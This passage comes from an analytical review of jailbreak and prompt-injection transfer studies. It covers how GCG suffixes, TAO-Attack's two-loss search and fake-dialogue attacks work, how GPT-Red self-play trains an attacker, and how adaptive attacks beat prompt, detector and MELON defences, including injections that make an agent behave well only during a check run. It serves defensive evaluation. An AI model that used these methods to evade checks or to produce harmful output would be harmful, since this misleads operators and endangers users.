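| March 2026 | Xu and colleagues, TAO-Attack | Vicuna-7B | The same four | Unreadable | Harmful requests | One | 82%, 8%, 6%, 4% |
| May 2026 | Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Readable | Harmful requests | One, using attacks that had worked on the source | 90%, 70%, 70%, 17.5%, 15% |
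| June 2026 | Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Unreadable, around a plain instruction | Injected actions | Average over repeated runs, on tasks that had worked on the source | Under 2%, under 2%, 2–8% |
| November 2026 | Reflection | People | Kimi K3, Beam, Inkling 1T (all open) | Readable | Injected actions | One | 0.0%, 3.1%, 43.4% |

The safest comparisons are within a single paper. The two rows from Huang and colleagues share a source, a set of requests and a judge, and so do the two from Xu and colleagues. The rows on system prompts, product rankings and injected actions measure other failures, so they are not evidence of the trend for jailbreaks.

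The most comparable results from different papers are for plain GCG from Vicuna to GPT-3.5, which succeeded 34.3% of the time in 2023 and 30% in 2026. The versions of both models had changed, and the later judge was stricter, but there is no sign of a large drop. On GPT-4, the 2023 rate was 34.5%, but plain GCG succeeded 0% of the time in the two later tests, on GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Most of that drop had probably happened by 2024, when Meade and colleagues saw little effect on GPT-4.

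Almost every row reports a new search, so the table mostly shows how well the methods work, not whether the published strings still work. The exception is Reflection's row, which reuses a fixed message from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. No study in the table tested both old and new strings on both old and new models, so the results cannot distinguish models that block known strings from models that resist the method itself.

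### A stronger suffix against old targets

Xu and colleagues started from the familiar problem that a model may agree to a harmful request and then refuse or write something useless. Their search uses two losses in turn. The first is

L₁ = −log *p*(*y* | *x*) + α log *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*)

where *x* is the prompt with its suffix, *y* is the opening the attacker wants, and *r* is a refusal that the source model gave earlier. The weight α sets how much the second term matters. Lowering this loss makes the opening more likely and makes the refusal less likely to follow it. Once the model produces the opening, the search switches to a second loss, which replaces *r* with whatever harmless continuation the model has just written. If refusals return, the search goes back to the first loss.

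Xu and colleagues also changed how the search shortlists token swaps. GCG's estimate combines the direction of a change with its size, so a large change that points partly the wrong way can outrank a smaller, better-aimed one. They filter by direction first and consider size afterwards. On Llama-2, this filtering alone raised the success rate from 55% to 65%. When they also added the first loss and dropped an instruction that made the model describe its own answer as harmful, the rate reached 100%.

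They optimized one suffix on Vicuna-7B using 25 harmful requests, then tested its transfer on the full set that included those 25. All the reported rates are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with a set of 50. If the set did have 50 requests, half of them had already been used to optimize the suffix, and the 8% rate on GPT-4 Turbo represents four requests and the 4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash two. I-GCG, an earlier variant of GCG, also reached 4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

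The gain on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 30% to 82%, is too large to dismiss, even though each method produced only one suffix and results vary a lot between runs. The other gains could easily be luck. Greater success on the source model also doesn't guarantee better transfer. With a separate suffix for each request, I-GCG broke Llama-2 every time, compared with 54% for GCG, but its universal suffix from Vicuna did no better than GCG's on three of the four closed models.

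The target models were old by the time the paper appeared. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo date from 2023, Gemini 1.5 Flash from 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was more than a year old. Xu and colleagues did not test GPT-5, which had been on sale since August 2025. Their 82% result shows that a better search can still find a suffix that transfers to a weak closed model, but it is not an estimate for the models companies were selling in 2026.

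### Readable conversations from a stronger source

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues optimized a whole conversation instead of a suffix. An attacker model writes a fake dialogue that ends with the harmful request, and in which the assistant appears to have been helping with something related. The target receives the whole dialogue in a single query. A judge scores the reply from 0, a full refusal, to 5, a detailed guide that a novice could follow. The attacker model then uses high-scoring dialogues as examples for its next attempt.

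Because partly harmful replies earn partial credit, the search can improve before it fully succeeds. With up to 100 attempts per request, it got replies with a harm score of at least 4 for 90% of 50 harmful requests to GPT-OSS-120B, and for all 50 with each of three other open models. The researchers call this measure "ASR@4", where the 4 is the minimum harm score, not the number of attempts.

They then took 40 dialogues that had scored 5 on GPT-OSS-120B and sent them unchanged to five closed models.

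| Target | Complete refusals (score 0) | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 40 | 90.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 of 40 | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5 | 4 of 40 | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 40 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 40 | 15.0% | 5.0% |

These rates are high for attacks developed without feedback from the targets. They cover only the 40 attacks that scored a perfect 5 on GPT-OSS-120B, so the rates for all 50 original requests would be lower. Only seven of the 40 also scored 5 on GPT-5.

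The scoring makes this result less certain. GPT-OSS-120B was both the source model and the main judge, so it scored the closed models' replies to dialogues that the search had selected because it rated their results highly. Nobody checked its scores by hand. The researchers also did not report how the closed models responded to the plain requests. On GPT-OSS-120B, plain requests never reached a score of 4, but the reworded request at the end of each dialogue did so 48% of the time when sent alone. Much of the effect may therefore come from the rewording.

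Operators should also be careful with these figures because the fake dialogues typically begin with a system message written by the attacker. Someone with their own account can send one through a programming interface, but a furniture shop's customer normally controls only the user's messages. The attack therefore replaces the shop's rules instead of having to overcome them. When the researchers put the same content into one ordinary user message, the success rate on GPT-OSS-120B fell from 90% to 72%. They did not repeat that comparison on the closed models.

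### Whether gibberish has faded

In the table of results by date, unreadable text seems to fail while readable text still works, but readability cannot explain the whole difference. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 70% of the readable dialogues and followed fewer than 2% of the GCG injections from Qwen3-4B. The GCG test also measured injected actions instead of harmful answers, and its source model was much weaker.

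Huang and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they used the same source model, requests and targets throughout. On GPT-4o, their search, which starts from a handwritten jailbreak, did far better than GCG, with or without IRIS. This is good evidence that handwritten text helps, though the searches also differ in other ways.

However, readable text does not always transfer. When Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues moved their dialogues between open models, the results depended heavily on the source model. The table shows the share of dialogues that scored at least 4 on each target.

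| Source | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |

Dialogues from the two weaker models almost never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, even though they were readable. The size of the source model is a poor guide to transfer here, since dialogues from Llama-3.1-70B did worse on GPT-OSS-20B than those from Qwen3-8B.

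This suggests that readable attacks also help indirectly, by letting the attacker use a stronger source model. The dialogue search broke GPT-OSS-20B on every request, while the short GCG searches that Tan, Li and colleagues ran rarely broke it, even with access to its weights. An attacker who relies on GCG may therefore have to use an old, weak source such as Vicuna.

Plain unreadable suffixes from small models have become nearly useless against the newer closed models in these tests. The tests don't show that this is true of unreadable text in general, because nobody in these studies made a successful unreadable suffix on a model as robust as GPT-OSS-120B and then tried it on GPT-5. The search algorithms that Claude and other agents designed might make that experiment possible.

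### What could have caused the decline

When an old attack string stops working, a good explanation is that the company blocked it. Blocking known strings cannot explain why newly optimized suffixes fail on GPT-4 Turbo, because OpenAI had not seen them before. Blocking also did little to stop the method on GPT-3.5, where new strings still worked years after Zou and colleagues warned OpenAI.

A filter might detect the method rather than a specific string. A program that measures how predictable each word is can flag gibberish even if the string is new. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues mention this as a weakness of GCG. Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's filters rejected about two-fifths of their attempts on o1-mini. But when Xu and colleagues sent the same suffix to two OpenAI models, it worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI could have put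 the same gibberish filter in front of both, so unless it protected only GPT-4 Turbo, most of that difference must come from the models themselves.

Meade and colleagues' results suggest that preference training lowers transfer rates, since GCG strings transferred especially badly to open models that had it. GPT-3.5 also had preference training but is still the easiest target in the table, so if this explanation is right, the amount and kind of training must matter. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues similarly credit Anthropic's safety training for the low rates on both Claude models. That is plausible, but they tested Claude only through its public interface and could not separate the effect of training from that of any filters around the model.

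Open models allow a controlled test. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) trained five of them to resist jailbreaks borrowed from other models, without showing them any attack strings. They hypothesized that strings transfer because models organize harmful requests in similar ways internally. They measured this similarity with a score based on which requests each model represents similarly, so it can compare models with different internals. They then trained a small set of added weights to lower the score between the defended model and a second, unchanged model on 30 harmful requests. Other terms in the loss pushed harmful requests toward refusal and kept the response to harmless text close to the original.

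The team tested the result on 2,000 GCG prompts, 100 from each of 20 source models. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of transferred strings fell from 36% to about 1%. No defended model had a rate above 1.1%, and two had a rate of zero. A change in training can therefore sharply reduce transfer without a filter or a list of known strings. It is unknown whether the companies behind closed models do anything similar.

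Wertheizer and colleagues' results give less support to the idea that transfer has fallen because closed models have grown too different from Vicuna. Among models of the same family, greater internal similarity went with much more transfer (a rank correlation of 0.91). Between families, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.34), so on these figures a growing distance from Vicuna would not predict falling transfer. Angell and colleagues found a positive relationship using a different measure and many more kinds of jailbreak, so the question is open.

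OpenAI says it has trained every production model since GPT-5.3 against automated attackers. That was too late to explain the early drop in transfer rates, since GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5 already resisted plain GCG strings, but it may explain much of what has happened since.

### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacker model, by self-play. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid failure it caused, such as a successful prompt injection. A varied group of defender models earned rewards for resisting the attacks and for finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. Each simulated scenario defined what the attacker controlled, for example an email, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool. OpenAI reports using about as much computation for this training as for some of its largest post-training runs.

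The finished attacker could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. On a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6.

An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injections that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks. The name suggests text that imitates the model's own reasoning, which people had also used in the 2025 agent contest. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, Sol failed about a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in needless refusals, so Sol's improvement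 did not come just from doing less.

GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000, averaged over scenarios that OpenAI kept out of training. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

More importantly, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from the same GPT-Red that produced this figure. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it on GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red could revise its attacks between attempts but could not learn the new model's remaining weaknesses through further training. A new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

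A small attacker model that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained on weaker members of the GPT-5.6 family succeeded in 2.9% of single attempts on Sol, which it had never attacked during training. Those attempts were indirect injections in a different benchmark, so the 2.9% and 0.05% rates do not measure the same thing, but the higher rate does show that 0.05% is not Sol's general failure rate. The 0.05% is also not a transfer rate from open-weight models, because GPT-Red learned by attacking OpenAI's own models.

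### What the failure of a borrowed string shows

Suppose an evaluator tries strings from open models on a closed one. An adaptive attacker could send the same strings and then try something else, so for the same cases and the same number of attempts with each string,

success rate of borrowed strings ≤ success rate of an adaptive attacker ≤ 100%

The measured transfer rate is only a lower bound on how often the strongest attack would succeed against the model. A high rate therefore proves that the model has a weakness, but when the rate is low, the strongest attack's success rate could still be anything from that rate up to 100%.

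If a string fails on 50 randomly chosen requests, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it works on fewer than about 6% of similar requests, because (1 − 0.058)^50 is about 0.05. This limit applies only to that string. Another string from the same search might do much better, and the calculation does not cover other methods.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. When the researchers chose an attack for each defence, tailored it and gave it plenty of computing power, most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

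The defences worked in very different ways:

- Some add instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. An attack that presented the injected action as a necessary first step toward the user's own goal got around this.
- Some train the model on examples of attacks. The attacker model often beat these by imitating a system prompt.
- Some put a separate detector in front of the model. Adaptive attacks beat three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time, using text that looked like an ordinary office note.
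- Some rely on a secret. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and checks whether it takes the same actions. The search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about this check. Once the attacker knew, it wrote injections that told the model to behave well during the second run, and the rate rose to 95%.

The study did not test transfer between models, and its fixed attacks were mostly known prompts from earlier work. But a string transferred from another model is also a fixed attack, because nobody has adjusted it to the target model's defences. Several other studies allow the same kind of comparison.

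| Model or defence | Failure tested | Fixed or borrowed text | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompting defences (*The Attacker Moves Second*) | Injected actions | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign (*The Attacker Moves Second*) | Injected actions | 2% | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers, a training defence | Harmful requests | 0–1%, GCG strings from other models (Wertheizer and colleagues) | 100%, trained attacker (*The Attacker Moves Second*) |
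| Llama-3-8B with AnchorRep (Wertheizer and colleagues) | Harmful requests | 1.1%, GCG strings from other models | 42%, TAP run on the defended model |
| GPT-5 (Hofer and colleagues) | Injected actions | Under 1%, GCG strings from open models | 4.7%, TAP run on GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Injected actions | 10.0%, one handwritten text (Reflection) | 71.4%, trained attacker (Yin, Jin and colleagues) |

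The two figures for Circuit Breakers come from different papers with different requests, and those for DeepSeek come from different versions of the same 560 cases, run with different agent software. The other rows are closer comparisons. The AnchorRep row is especially informative because it compares borrowed GCG strings and TAP attacks on the same defended model. The defence stopped almost every borrowed string but lowered TAP's success rate only from 50% to 42%. Across direct attacks, it reduced the success rate in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model.

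In the DeepSeek row, the stronger attack was also transferred, because its attacker model was never trained against DeepSeek. So the failure of one transferred text does not show that other transferred attacks will fail.

GPT-5 is the hardest target in the table, with a success rate of 4.7%. That rate is an average over individual attempts by the version of TAP that searched for wording to fit many tasks. But Hofer and colleagues repeated the search four times, and at least one attempt succeeded on 30% of the 80 combinations of user task and attacker's goal. Fake system alerts and orders from supposed administrators worked on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5, where the successful injections fitted the task the model was already doing. An attacker who tested only on Qwen would have had little reason to try injections of that kind.

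*The Attacker Moves Second* tested whether each defence could be broken, and deliberately did not study the resources this would take. The researchers set no tight limit on computing and sometimes let the attacker see a detector's confidence score, so the high success rates don't predict what an ordinary outsider would achieve. Automated searches can also miss weaknesses. On a subset of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a contest collectively succeeded on all of them. A defence may therefore still be breakable even if a strong adaptive attack fails against it.

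Reflection reported both kinds of test for its model Beam. The fixed injection worked in 3.1% of cases in one benchmark and 3.6% in another, but Reflection states that these results do not measure resistance to attackers who adapt. The company also hired Gray Swan AI to test Beam with Shade, an automated attacker, in 85 scenarios where an agent reads outside text. Individual attempts rarely worked, but Shade could make up to 200 in each scenario, which was enough to find a successful attack in most of them.

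Shade's injection attacker was trained against Claude models, so it may have been a weaker test of Beam than an attacker trained against Beam would have been. For this reason, Reflection warns against using the results to rank models.

### Transfer tests as regression checks

Fixed strings are still worth keeping because they take little compute to run and are easy to repeat. Software developers use regression tests to check that an update has not brought back an old fault. An evaluator can likewise replay a collection of attacks whenever the developer releases a new model, the operator edits the system prompt or someone changes a filter. Training an attacker model for every small update would take far too much compute.

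In Reflection's results, the same handwritten injection worked 17.9% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Flash and never on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If the rate returned to 18% in a later version, a check with 50 test cases would almost certainly detect it. The check could miss a much smaller increase, since an attack that works 1% of the time has only a 39% chance of succeeding even once in 50 cases.

The check can also show whether a defence has any effect. Reflection added a short policy to the agent's instructions, telling it to treat tool outputs as data and ignore any commands in them. On GPT-OSS-120B, the injection's success rate fell from 32.5% to 5.2% in the first benchmark, with almost no loss of ordinary performance. This result was useful and took very little work to get, but it does not show that the policy would stop an adaptive attacker. The results for prompting defences in *The Attacker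 Moves Second* are a reason to doubt that it would.

A low rate can be misleading even as a regression check if the system has become less capable. In the second benchmark, Nemotron 3 Ultra resisted the injection about as well as Beam, but it completed only 21.7% of the users' tasks without an attack. The evaluator should therefore run the ordinary tasks too. The evaluator should also try each string on a model where it is known to work, because a formatting mistake that damages the string could otherwise look like an improvement in security.

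The collection needs new attacks from time to time, including some that the evaluator keeps private. A shop's collection should include attempts to break the shop's own rules, such as a plain request for a discount and a few handwritten tricks, because an assistant could resist every borrowed jailbreak and still agree to give furniture away. Any attack that succeeds reveals a fault to fix. If they all fail, the shop has learned only that these attacks do not work on this version of its assistant, and anyone who needs to know more will have to pay for an adaptive test.
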